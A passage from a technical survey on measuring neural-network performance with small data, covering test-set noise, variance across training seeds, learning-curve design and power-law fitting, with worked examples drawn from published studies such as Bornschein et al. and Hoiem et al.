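- *Fair Comparison* (2021) trained bird classifiers on one to ten images per species. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, and the spread narrowed as the number of images grew.
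- In a very small language model, *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) also found that results varied less between runs as the training sample grew.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, tried to separate the causes of variation between training runs. They fine-tuned two language models with 1,000 labelled examples, a fifth of which served as the validation set. They changed each cause ten times while holding the others fixed, and repeated this with 100 different settings of the others. A cause's importance score is above zero if it varied the results more than all the others together. The score averaged 0.34 for the choice of which examples to label and 0.52 for the split into training, validation and test data. For the order of the examples and the starting weights, average scores were positive on two-class tasks but mostly negative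 on tasks with more classes.

Part of the large variation between data splits is test-set noise, because a new split also changes the test examples. The same problem affects a widely cited result from *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021). The researchers repeated training 200 times for each source of variation on five tasks, two of which had fewer than 3,000 examples. Redrawing the data caused the most variation, and changing the starting weights usually caused less than half as much variance. But each redraw replaced both the training and test examples. On the three classification tasks, the spread was close to what the binomial formula predicts from the size of the test set alone, so most of the effect probably came from the test examples.

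Repeated training runs differ for reasons beyond test-set noise. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted an image model to new kinds of object from a few examples, using three seeds per dataset. The standard deviation across seeds averaged 28% of the mean score. It was lowest on the dataset with the smallest test set (34 images) and among the highest on the dataset with the largest (500 images).

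### What averaging over runs can repair

Training more networks and averaging their scores reduces the effect of training variation, but it cannot make a small test set representative. In the 100-image example, every run got the same 10 images wrong. Another test set might have contained 6 or 14 such images, which would have raised or lowered all the scores together, so the spread between runs does not reflect this source of noise.

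Suppose that a researcher trains *K* networks, each with a new seed and a new training sample, and tests them all on the same *n* examples. As an estimate of the method's average accuracy, the mean score has a variance of approximately

*V*/*K* + *A*/(*nK*) + *B*/*n*

*V* is the variance of the true error, *A* is the average of *r*(1 − *r*), and *B* is the variance of *r* from one example to another. The number of runs does not affect the last term. *A* and *B* add up to *p*(1 − *p*), the quantity in the standard-error formula for a single network, where *p* is now the average accuracy. In the case of the 100 images, *A* is 0.05 and *B* is 0.11. With a standard deviation of 2 points in true error, the typical error of the average would be:

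| Test images | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 points | 3.4 points | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With 100 test images, ten scores would have a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Researchers often divide that by √10, which gives a standard error of just under 1 point, but the real standard error is 3.4 points.

All 60,000 scores in Jordan's experiment came from the same 10,000 images, so even their average could typically be off by about 0.18 points. This estimate comes from subtracting the variance between runs from the variance given by the binomial formula, which Jordan notes is about 2.5 times as large. The formula includes noise from the choice of images, which the spread between runs leaves out because every run shares it.

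*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) illustrates the risk of judging small improvements on a small test set. The study tested classifiers on 656 photographs of the back of the eye and found standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three seeds. With so few photographs, the standard error of a single network's accuracy was larger, about 1.1 or 1.2 points. A new way of combining networks counted as an improvement only if it gained more than 0.45 points on average and did better with every seed. Neither candidate passed, but one could have passed by getting little more than three extra photographs right.

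If every run uses the same training examples, the effect of those examples does not average out either. Suppose three quarters of the variance in true error comes from the choice of examples. Ten seeds on one training set, tested on 10,000 images, would then leave a typical error of about 1.8 points instead of 0.7. Bouthillier and colleagues found that averaging many runs with different starting weights was, at best, about as precise as averaging two runs in which everything changed, including the data split and the search for good settings. Changing everything except the settings worked much better, and 100 runs took 21 hours of computing instead of 1,070. As with cross-validation, however, no number of runs could correct for an unusual dataset.

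| What to add | When it helps most | What it does not reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Networks trained on the same examples differ by more than test-set noise can explain | The effect of the particular training examples, and the noise shared by all runs on one test set |
| New training samples | The conclusion is about a method at a given training-set size, and all runs so far used the same examples | The noise shared by all runs on one test set |
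| Test examples | The standard error is as large as the difference of interest, or the conclusion is about one finished network | Training variation |

A paired test can show whether the training seed affects true error. If all runs had the same true error, about 5% of pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applied this test to training seeds and found more significant pairs than expected on one language benchmark and fewer on another. Once the test is large, enlarging it further may help little. For an image generator, *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that retraining changed the quality score 3.2 times as much as generating new images from the same model.

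Smaller differences between methods take more runs to detect. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per method to detect a difference of 6.3 points with 90% power, and about 40 to detect 3.2 points. They could not run even 11. Their standard deviation was also uncertain because it came from three runs. If scores are normally distributed, a 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs goes from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. With 25 runs, it goes from about 0.8 to 1.4 times the estimate.

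*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that learn by trial and error, shows how to use such estimates to plan the next experiment. It separately measures how much scores vary between seeds, between test environments and between repeated tests of the same agent, and how much the difficulty of an environment depends on the seed. It then calculates how many seeds are needed to detect a given difference with 80% power. The same approach works for classifiers, with test examples in place of environments.

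## How learning curves over training-set size are measured

Researchers measure a method's learning curve by training and testing it at several training-set sizes. The curve shows how much the method would gain from more examples, which a test at one size cannot do. Using several sizes adds sources of error, because changing the training-set size can also change the test set, the best settings and the length of training.

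Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, distinguish two kinds of curve. An individual learning curve plots the true error of a single network at each size. Any one training set can be unusual, so researchers are normally more interested in the expected learning curve, ē(*n*), which averages over training sets and random seeds. To estimate it, they train *K* networks at each size and average their test errors:

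estimate of ē(*n*) = (1/*K*) × sum of the *K* test errors

The training-set sizes at which researchers measure a learning curve are called anchors. Many neural-network researchers also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against training time, which Viering and Loog call a training curve.

### The procedure

1. Set aside a test set, or decide how each run will get its test examples.
2. Choose anchors on a logarithmic scale, for example 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 examples.
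3. Draw several training sets at each anchor, with the same proportion of each class.
4. For each training set, choose the settings again, using only the examples in that set.
5. Train a network with those settings and a new seed, and test it once.
6. Average the test errors at each anchor and show the uncertainty of each average.

Error usually falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so equally spaced anchors put most measurements where error changes little. Doubling the size each time also takes less computation. The five anchors in the list add up to 1,550 training examples per repetition, while sixteen equal steps of 50 would add up to 6,800. However, a coarse grid can miss bumps in the curve. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of learning curves on 265 tabular datasets, starts at 16 examples and uses eight anchors per doubling, four times as many as an earlier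 version. Most of its methods are not neural networks, but they include a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network.

Viering and Loog recommend choosing the hyperparameters again for every training set, because the best values can depend strongly on its size. Hyperparameters chosen only at 800 examples would put the method at a disadvantage when it is trained on 50. The labelled examples used to choose the hyperparameters count towards the training-set size plotted on the curve.

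In the earlier version of the database, missing values were filled in using the whole dataset, so even the smallest training sets benefited from examples they did not contain. Yan and colleagues consider this acceptable for someone who has all the data and only wants a quick comparison of methods, but not for estimating how many examples a new project needs. They therefore provide a second version of the database in which each training set is prepared separately.

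More repetitions are usually needed at small anchors, where the choice of examples matters most. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* used several seeds only at selected sizes and one fixed seed elsewhere, because the differences between seeds shrank quickly as the training set grew. Using one seed saves computing time at large anchors but would be risky at small ones.

The uncertainty band around a learning curve can show either how much single networks differ or the standard error of their average score. If 16 networks trained on the same number of examples have scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the first band is ±2 points and the second is ±0.5 points (2/√16). Viering and Loog describe the wider band as common practice, while Yan and colleagues plot the narrower one. Neither band includes the noise that all the runs share when they use the same test examples.

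A bump in the curve may also be due to chance. Yan and colleagues find the largest rise in error between any two anchors and test whether it is significant, using a stricter threshold to account for the number of pairs. With 40 anchors there are 780 pairs, so the usual 5% threshold becomes 0.006%. The test assumes that the repetitions are independent, but they come from overlapping splits of the same dataset, so it may still find chance rises significant too often.

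### Nested and independent training sets

Training sets at different anchors can be independent or nested. In a nested design, the 100 examples at one anchor might include the 50 from the previous anchor. This imitates a project that collects data over time. It also makes the difference between neighbouring anchors less noisy, because their training sets share examples. But if the first 50 examples are unusual, they affect every later point. Independent training sets avoid this, although the curve will be more uneven if there are only a few runs per anchor.

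Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, say that whether to measure the learning curve of one dataset or the average over many depends on what a project needs to know. A team that already has some examples wants to know how much adding more would improve results from its own dataset, while a team with none needs the average over many possible datasets.

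Researchers make most published learning curves by repeatedly drawing smaller training sets from a finished dataset. Beleites and colleagues call these retrospective curves. Small training sets drawn this way have little in common, and their average result is close to the expected curve, but large ones are nearly identical. Two random sets of 100 from a pool of 1,000 share 10 examples on average, while two sets of 950 share about 902. The spread between runs shrinks as the sets grow partly because they overlap more. If the model were simply the mean of its training values, the spread at 950 would be 22% of the spread between independent samples of that size.

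Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, divided their training images into separate parts so that training sets of the same size shared no images. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained 16 networks on 25 images per class, eight on 50, four on 100, two on 200 and one on all 400. Because they trained only one network at the largest size, the spread in results cannot be measured there.

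### Batches and updates

A neural network updates its weights after each small batch of training examples. With batches of 64, one pass through 100 examples takes two updates, and one pass through 10,000 takes 157. After 50 passes, the network trained on 100 examples has had 100 updates, and the one trained on 10,000 has had 7,850. If the first network does badly, the reason may be too few updates rather than too few examples, as Mosbach and colleagues found when they fine-tuned language models.

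If both networks instead get 7,850 updates, the small-data network sees each of its examples about 3,900 times and might overfit. A compromise is to choose the length of training separately for each training-set size. Hoiem and colleagues kept the batch size at 64 for most networks and split each training set two to one. They trained on the larger part and used the smaller part to decide when to lower the learning rate and when to stop, then trained again on the whole set with the same schedule. However, they chose the initial learning rate once, on one subset, so their settings were only partly adapted to each size.

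### Where the test examples come from

A fixed test set contains the same examples at every anchor. If those examples are unusually hard, they lower accuracy at every anchor but have less effect on the differences between anchors. Suppose accuracy rises from 75% to 80% between two anchors, the test set has 300 examples, and one network is right and the other wrong on 20% of them. The standard error of the gain is 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 if each network had its own 300 test examples.

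A fixed test set has the disadvantage that its examples are never available for training. When labels are scarce, cross-validation can use every example for both training and testing. *Seer* (2026), a work on fitting learning curves, describes how to use it at several anchors, the training-set sizes at which the curve is measured. With 101 examples split into three parts, the largest training sets contain the 67 or 68 examples outside the test part. For a smaller anchor, the researcher draws a random subset of that size from those examples and tests on the same part. As in ordinary cross-validation, the results are not independent, which *Seer* treats as unavoidable with so little data.

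Viering and Loog note that in cross-validation the size of the training folds limits how far the curve can extend, especially with few folds. When the training set is small, the leftover examples in the training folds are not used for testing either, which seems wasteful. As a good alternative, they suggest a remainder test set of all the examples not in the training set, which allows any training-set size and leaves no example unused. They add that repeated tests of this kind are not independent.

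A remainder test set also shrinks as the training set grows. With a pool of 1,000 examples and an accuracy of 80% throughout, a single split has these errors:

| Training examples | Test examples | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 500 | 500 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 800 | 200 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 900 | 100 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| 950 | 50 | 5.7 | 11.1 |

The noise is greatest at the end of the curve, where extra training examples help least. On the invented learning curve from the discussion of splits, where the error is 0.10 + *n*^(−0.5), going from 800 to 950 training examples lowers the error by only 0.3 percentage points, while the standard error doubles.

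Repeated splits help when few examples are left for testing. With 1,000 examples, eighteen splits that each use 950 for training provide 900 test predictions in total, as many as one split that uses 100 for training. But because all the splits draw on the same 1,000 examples, even the average over a very large number of them could be off by about a percentage point.

| Design for a pool of 1,000 | Largest training set | Test predictions per anchor | Networks per anchor |
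|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set of 300 | 700 | 300 | 1 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 900 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Remainder test set, one split | 950 in this example | 900 falling to 50 | 1 |

A large fixed test set is the best choice when labelled examples are plentiful. With only 1,000 labelled examples in total, cross-validation is usually better, because it uses every example for testing at each training-set size on the curve.

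### When the pool is the whole domain

The standard errors in the table assume that the pool is a sample from a larger source. In some artificial problems, the pool contains every possible input. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn a string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. With strings of seven digits, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs. They trained on 64 and tested on the other 64.

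A network that gets 8 of those 64 wrong has an error of exactly 12.5% on the inputs it has not seen. This figure has no test-set noise because the 64 are all the unseen inputs. If the network also fits all its training examples, its error over the whole domain is half that, 6.25%, so a study has to state which of the two it reports.

The result can still vary with the starting weights and the choice of the 64 training inputs. Mingard and colleagues trained from 1,000 different sets of starting weights for each function. Averaging over many random splits would also account for the choice of inputs, and this average would approach the exact answer for that function, unlike an average over splits of a sampled pool.

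It is therefore less of a problem here that the test set shrinks as the training set grows. With 120 training inputs, only eight would remain for testing, so a single network's score could only change in steps of 12.5 percentage points. Each score would still be exact for its network, and averaging over enough splits would give a precise mean. However, a conclusion about Boolean functions in general requires tests on many functions. Mingard and colleagues compared functions of different complexity.

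### Learning curves from 25 examples per class

Beleites and colleagues tested whether researchers can measure a learning curve with as few examples as many laboratories have. Studies in their field, which uses light to analyse cells and tissue, typically have 5 to 25 independent cases per class. The team used about 2,550 spectra of single cells from five classes: red blood cells, white blood cells and three kinds of tumour cell. Their classifier compressed each spectrum to at most ten numbers and then separated the classes with a linear rule, so it was not a neural network.

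They simulated 100 small projects, each collecting cells one at a time until it had 25 per class. At every size, they trained classifiers by five-fold cross-validation, repeated with 100 different divisions into folds. They tested the same classifiers on the cells held out in cross-validation and on a large test set of about 350 to 540 cells per class. Because the classifiers were the same, any difference between the two curves came from the test examples.

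With 20 training cells per class, the classifiers recognised nearly all red blood cells, about 90% of white blood cells and about two thirds of the cells from one breast cancer line. Cross-validation reproduced the general shape of the learning curve for red blood cells, but its curve for the breast cancer cells did not resemble the one from the large test set. In simulated data, where the researchers could generate as many test spectra as they wanted, one project's classifiers were exceptionally good at recognising white blood cells after 4 to 10 training examples. The cross-validation curve did not show this and had two dips instead.

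The binomial formula explains the difference between cell types. If a classifier recognises two thirds of the cells in a class, a test on 25 of them has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, enough to hide most of a learning curve. If it recognises 99%, the standard error is only 2 points. Repeating the cross-validation 100 times did not reduce this error, because it tested the same 25 cells each time. This sampling error applies equally to neural networks.

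Beleites and colleagues conclude that testing a good but imperfect classifier usually takes at least 75 to 100 cases per class, so five classes would need at least 375 to 500. The recommendation is per class because they measured sensitivity, the share of each class that the classifier recognises. When a classifier recognises 90 of 100 cells, their 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 83% to 94%, which they consider too wide for a practical judgement. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points takes about 140 cases.

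Comparing a new method with an old one can take more test cases. Suppose the old method recognised 75% of cells in a test on only 25 cells, and the new one truly recognises 90%. Beleites and colleagues calculate that the chance of demonstrating the improvement is at most 62%, however large the new method's test set is. An 80% chance requires at least 100 test cells for each method.

They deliberately treated the spectra as independent, although many came from the same donor or the same batch of cells, to get a test set large enough to serve as a reference. When they kept donors and batches separate, recognition of the breast cancer line fell from 75% to 38%, where guessing would give about 20%. The experiment is therefore good evidence about test-set noise, but not about how well the method recognises cancer cells. The paper gives the size of the simulated test set as 20,000 spectra per class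 in some places and 40,000 in another, but either is large enough to keep the standard error below 0.4 percentage points.

### Fitting a curve to the measurements

A fitted curve combines the measurements at all anchors and can predict the error at other sizes. Hoiem and colleagues use a power law with an offset:

e(*n*) = *a* + *b n*^*c*

Here *a* is the error that would remain with unlimited training data, *b* sets the size of the error that more data can remove, and *c* is a negative number that determines how quickly that removable error shrinks. If *c* is −0.5, four times as much data halves the removable error.

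The researchers choose *a* and *b* to minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the measured errors and the curve. Each network trained at size *n* has the weight

1 / (*F* × σ²)

where *F* is the number of networks at that size and σ² is the variance of their errors. Dividing by σ² gives noisy measurements less influence. Dividing by *F* stops the 16 networks at the smallest size from outweighing the single network at the largest.

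With one to 16 networks per size, the researchers cannot estimate σ² reliably at each anchor. They assume instead that it follows a simple rule:

σ² = σ₀² + *s*²/*n*

The first term represents random starting weights and other chance effects in training, and does not depend on training-set size. Hoiem and colleagues set it to 0.02 in all their experiments, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14 points if errors are in percentage points. The second term represents the choice of training examples and shrinks as the training set grows. They estimate *s*² from all the networks on a curve together. To find *c*, they try values from −0.99 to −0.01, with a small penalty for distance from −0.5.

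They checked the method by leaving out one training-set size at a time and predicting its error from the others. Across 16 kinds of classifier on CIFAR-100, the typical prediction error was 1.04 points with their weights, 1.10 with weights divided only by σ², and 1.21 with equal weights. Dividing only by σ² would be the most precise method if the power law were exactly right and the errors were independent. Their weights, which give each size similar influence, make more sense if the power law is only an approximation, but the difference between 1.04 and 1.10 was not statistically significant.

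Small changes in the measurements can greatly change *a*, *b* and *c*, because a change in one can compensate for a change in another. Hoiem and colleagues therefore advise against comparing these parameters between curves. They report two more stable numbers for a chosen size *N*, usually the full training set. One is the error at that size, e(*N*). The other is data-reliance, which measures how strongly the error depends on the amount of data:

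β = −2*bc N*^*c*

For a training set *d* times as large, the predicted error is approximately

e(*N*) + (1/√*d* − 1) × β

Suppose the error at *N* is 20% and the data-reliance is 8 points. With a quarter of the data, 1/√*d* is 2, so the predicted error is 20 + 8 = 28%. With four times as much data, 1/√*d* is 0.5, so the predicted error is 20 − 4 = 16%. If two methods have the same error at *N*, the one with the higher data-reliance should do better with more data and worse with less.

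Curves with the same error and data-reliance can have very different values of *c* and *a*:

| Exponent *c* | Error with a quarter of the data | Error at *N* | Error with four times the data | Error with unlimited data (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 26.9% | 20% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| −0.5 | 28.0% | 20% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| −0.7 | 29.4% | 20% | 16.5% | 14.3% |

The predictions differ by only one point with four times the data, too little for a small experiment to tell the curves apart, but by almost eight with unlimited data. Similarly, when Hoiem and colleagues repeatedly fitted curves to four simulated measurements, the error at *N* and the data-reliance remained stable, while *a* varied widely. They regard four times the largest measured size as the limit for accurate predictions.

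The formula also fails for very small training sets. In the same example, it predicts an impossible error of 172% with one four-hundredth of the data. On CIFAR-100, Hoiem and colleagues found that networks trained on fewer than 25 images per class no longer followed the power law. Their uncertainty bands treat *c* as known and leave out the noise from the test images, which all the networks share. This noise was small because the CIFAR-100 test set had 10,000 images, but with 100 test examples it could be larger than the band.

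Fits to small datasets can be biased as well as imprecise. Laber, Shedden and Yang (2018), in *An imputation method for estimating the learning curve in classification problems*, examined a common procedure that draws small training sets from the available data, tests on the remaining examples, fits a power law and extrapolates. In simulations with logistic regression, they started from 50 examples and predicted the error at 75 to 200 examples, and the predictions tended to be too optimistic. The procedure does not allow the fitted curve to rise, so the curve can match measured errors that fall too steeply because of noise, but not ones that rise with more data, and the two kinds of mistake don't cancel out. The study did not include neural networks, but the same would happen with any noisy learning curve fitted under these restrictions.

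As a remedy, Laber and colleagues fit a statistical model to the 50 examples, use it to generate artificial datasets of any size, and measure the learning curve on those. They then shift the curve to match the cross-validated error on the real data. This did better in their simulations and was useful up to about four times the original sample size. The method is harder to transfer because it requires a realistic model of how inputs and labels arise, which is much harder to build for photographs than for a few numerical measurements.

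Viering and Loog advise trying several formulas, reporting how well each fits, and testing the chosen one on training-set sizes not used to fit it. They warn against summarising a curve by its average performance over all the sizes measured, because the average treats every size as equally likely to matter and two curves that cross can have the same average.

### Current practice

Two studies use a fixed test set and draw repeated training samples, but differ in most other choices. Kruzel and Klein (2026), in *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, trained neural networks to recognise what people were doing, or where they carried their phones, from motion-sensor recordings. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report on a competition to predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. Some entries were neural networks, but the learning curves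 are for the winning models, which were built from decision trees.

| | Motion sensors | Births |
|---|---|---|
| Training sizes | Ten, equally spaced | Up to 1,688 people in a survey and about 4 million in official registers |
| Test set | Fixed | Fixed: 395 people for the survey, about a million for the registers |
| Samples per size | Several, number not stated | 30, but only one at 2 million and 3 million |
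| Settings | The same at every size | Chosen once per size for the survey, default values for the registers |

Kruzel and Klein's smallest training set was a tenth the size of the largest, and six of their ten sizes were at least half the largest, so their curves provide little information about very small training sets. They kept the network, learning rate and batch size constant to isolate the effect of data, and used a fixed validation set to decide when to stop training. The curves therefore describe one configuration, which may suit some training-set sizes better than others.

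The recordings were cut into one-second windows, each overlapping the next by half. If neighbouring windows fell on different sides of the split, half of a test window was also in the training data. Larger training samples would contain more of these neighbours, so this leakage could make the learning curve look steeper than it is. Sivak and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by keeping members of the same household on the same side of the split.

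The stated training sizes also cannot be right. Kruzel and Klein report up to 350,000 windows for each dataset, but the smallest dataset contains 1.8 hours of recordings, or about 13,000 overlapping windows. They may have counted individual sensor readings instead, since 1.8 hours at 50 readings per second gives 324,000 readings. If so, the largest training set would have about 14,000 windows and the smallest about 1,400.

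Kruzel and Klein fitted a logarithmic curve, accuracy = *a* log(*n*) + *b*, after finding that power laws and other formulas did worse. Viering and Loog consider this formula suspect because it rises without limit, while accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On one of Kruzel and Klein's datasets, which has 18 activities, the curve fitted to the two smallest training sizes predicts 127% accuracy at the largest size, and the curve fitted to all ten sizes gives 87%. A power law with an offset can match a logarithmic curve arbitrarily closely if its exponent *c* is close enough to zero, so it should not fit noticeably worse. Kruzel and Klein may have left out the offset, or their fitting procedure may not have found the best values.

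One proposed way to judge how many training-set sizes a pilot study needs is to compare a logarithmic curve fitted to the first few sizes with one fitted to nearly all of them. Close agreement shows that adding more sizes barely changes the fit, but it doesn't show that a logarithm is the right formula.

Sivak and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of actual births that a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that are correct. Their error bars contain the middle 95% of the 30 scores at each training-set size, so they show how much scores vary between training samples, not how precisely the average is known. The bars also leave out the uncertainty from the test set. For the best survey model, which scored 0.76, resampling the 395 test cases gave an interval of 0.68 to 0.83. Every point on the survey curve depends on the same 395 people,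 so the whole curve could be too high or too low by a similar amount.

At the largest training-set sizes on the survey curve, the 30 samples overlap heavily. Two random samples of 1,500 from 1,688 people would share about 89% of their members, so narrow error bars there do not mean that a new survey would give the same result. The researchers' conclusion that gains become small beyond about 1,000 people depends mainly on differences between sizes. A fixed test set measures these differences better than it measures the height of the curve.

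Both studies drew their training sets from larger collections, and a small part of a large dataset may not behave like a dataset that was small from the start. Shrivastava (2026), in *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, tested this with methods that generate artificial rows of data, some of them neural networks. Shrivastava scored each method by how well classifiers trained on its artificial rows performed on real ones. The study drew training sets of 200 to 20,000 rows from eight datasets, retuned the settings at every size, and evaluated each method with five seeds. It then compared the rankings of methods on these subsets with those on four clinical datasets that had only 179 to 460 training rows. The rankings agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation between 0.57 and 0.64, where 1 means identical order.

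The disagreement may come partly from the sizes of the validation and test sets. Shrivastava kept both at full size while shrinking the training set. For a dataset with 20,000 training rows, the validation and test sets had more than 6,000 rows each, so a method trained on 200 rows had its settings chosen on a validation set over thirty times as large. In the four small datasets, these sets had only about 60 to 150 rows each, few enough for chance to change the ranking of methods that perform similarly. Repeating the experiment on a large dataset with the validation and test sets also cut to 60 rows would show how much of the disagreement their size explains.

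## What learning-curve experiments found about neural networks

A network that does better than another after training on 100 examples might do worse after training on 10,000. Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, looked for such reversals among image networks and found none that stood out from the variation between runs. They suggested that large, well-tuned networks keep the same ranking at every training-set size. If so, comparing networks at one size would show which is better at every size. Other experiments, some with simpler classifiers and some with deep networks, have found rankings that change with training-set size and performance that gets worse with more data.

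### Large networks on small training sets

Bornschein and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of four image collections, from a few images per class up to the full training set. They always tested on the same large set of other images.

| Collection | Classes | Full training set | Test images | Runs per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 30 |
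| EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) | 47 | 112,800 | 18,800 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 30 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1.28 million | 50,000 | 5 |

One ImageNet training subset had about 2,300 images, or 2.3 per class. The test set had 50,000 images, more than twenty times as many, so the standard error of an accuracy measured on it is at most about 0.2 percentage points.

The researchers usually fitted the weights on 90% of each subset and used the other 10% for validation, calling it a calibration set. The training-set size included both parts. They chose the learning rate separately for each network and size from three to seven values. Within each dataset, they kept the number of updates the same at every size. On ImageNet this was 250,000 updates of 256 images each, so a network given 2,300 images was trained on each one roughly 30,000 times. Poor performance at that size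 was therefore not due to too few updates.

Most of their results use cross-entropy instead of the error rate. Cross-entropy is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so confident wrong answers raise it sharply. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, is right 80% of the time, and always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. Its cross-entropy is 1.38, twice the 0.69 it would get by giving both classes 50%. If it gave the same answers a probability of 80%, its cross-entropy would be 0.50.

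Large networks trained on few images become overconfident in this way. As training went on, their cross-entropy on new images rose sharply, while their error rate stayed about level. Bornschein and colleagues corrected this with temperature calibration. A network computes a raw score *z* for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Calibration first divides all the scores by one number, the temperature *T*:

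probability of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all classes *j*

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even without changing which class has the highest probability, so the error rate stays the same. The researchers adjusted *T* on the validation set throughout training. Calibrated cross-entropy no longer rose sharply and closely followed the error rate.

With calibration, they found no reason to use smaller networks for smaller training sets. On the 2,300 ImageNet images, a version of ResNet-101, a standard image network with 101 layers, did no worse with 16 times as many parameters. It needed about the same width to come close to its best performance with 10,000 images as with 1.2 million. On CIFAR-10, simple networks needed between 1,024 and 2,048 units per layer at every training-set size. The researchers saw only small irregularities in error, mostly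 in simple networks on CIFAR-10, where theory had suggested it might peak for networks just large enough to fit all their training examples.

### The ranking hypothesis

Bornschein and colleagues then compared different kinds of network, each large enough that doubling its size brought no noticeable gain. On the handwriting collections, they compared multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, with convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. On CIFAR-10, they added more refined designs. They picked five of these at regular intervals from a performance ranking, so that mediocre designs were included. On ImageNet, they compared standard networks with one that processes several glimpses of an image before classifying it.

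The researchers found no pair of networks whose learning curves crossed by more than the curves' uncertainty. They therefore hypothesised that if network A does better on average than network B at one training-set size, it does better at every other size, as long as the data come from the same source. The hypothesis assumes that both networks are well tuned and much larger than needed to fit their training examples. The researchers know of no theoretical argument for the hypothesis.

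Their criterion could miss real crossings. The uncertainty bands show one standard deviation between runs, so two bands overlap until the averages are two standard deviations apart. With 30 independent runs of each network, a gap of one standard deviation is almost four times its standard error. Two curves could therefore cross, with a statistically clear gap both before and after, while their bands still overlapped. The experiments show that large reversals did not occur among these networks, but smaller ones remain possible.

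### Why mid-sized training sets separated networks best

If the ranking is the same at every size, researchers can choose the size at which it is easiest to see. Bornschein and colleagues measured this with a signal-to-noise ratio. For two networks with a difference Δ in cross-entropy, it is

signal-to-noise ratio = |Δ| / standard deviation of Δ

With very few training examples, all networks do little better than guessing, so their cross-entropies are close to the logarithm of the number of classes. With unlimited examples, sufficiently large networks should all approach the lowest error that the data allow. The gap between two networks is therefore widest in between. Suppose the gap is 0.05 with a medium-sized training set and 0.01 with the full set, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01. The gap is then 2.5 standard deviations with the medium-sized set and 1 with the full set, so the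 difference between the networks is easier to detect with the smaller set.

On ImageNet, training on 128,000 images, a tenth of the total, gave a good ratio and finished after four to seven times fewer updates. The ImageNet ratios are rough because the researchers estimated them from only five runs. If results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation from five runs is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The ratio also leaves out noise from the choice of test images, because all runs share the same ones, but with 50,000 images this noise is small.

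"Mid-sized" here can mean 100,000 images. The best size for telling networks apart depends on how quickly they learn the task. In a project with 500 examples, all networks may still be close to guessing even when trained on all of them.

### The area under a learning curve

Learning curves for cross-entropy also measure how well a network compresses the labels of a dataset. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the images, and the sender transmits the labels one at a time. Before each label, both train the same network on all the labels sent so far. The network's probabilities determine the code for the next label, which takes −log *p* units if the correct label had probability *p*. The length of the whole message, the description length, is

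description length = −[ log *p*(first label) + log *p*(second label, given the first) + … ]

Each term is the cross-entropy of a network trained on the preceding examples, so the sum is approximately the area under the learning curve. A network that learns quickly gives a short message. Complexity counts against a network only if it makes the network learn more slowly, and this is the measure's form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

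Bornschein and colleagues trained at a limited number of training-set sizes and estimated the area under the learning curve between them. Each training set contained the previous one, and they tested on exactly the examples they would add next. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 saved 1.14 million units compared with VGG-16, an older network, or almost 0.9 per image. ResNet-101 saved another 87,000, and ResNet-152 another 37,000. The last saving is only about twice the stated uncertainty of just under 20,000.

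The area counts every example equally, which gives small training sets little weight. Guessing an ImageNet label gives a loss of log 1,000, or 6.9 units, so guessing the first 1,000 labels gives a total loss of about 6,900 units. That is less than a fifth of the smallest of these reductions in total loss. The area up to 1.28 million images therefore shows which network learns better over the whole range, but gives almost no indication of which is better with 1,000 images. A comparison for that size could sum the loss over only the first 1,000 images.

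### Pretraining, depth and fine-tuning

Hoiem and colleagues also found that large networks suit small training sets, if the networks have already learned from other images. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, they compared networks with random starting weights and networks pretrained on ImageNet. They either fine-tuned all the weights or trained only the final layer, and tested on 10,000 images. Their fitted curves give these error rates:

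| Network | 25 images per class | 100 per class | 400 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random start, all weights trained | 75% | 45% | 28% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained, final layer only | 46% | 37% | 32% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained, all weights trained | 43% | 27% | 19% |
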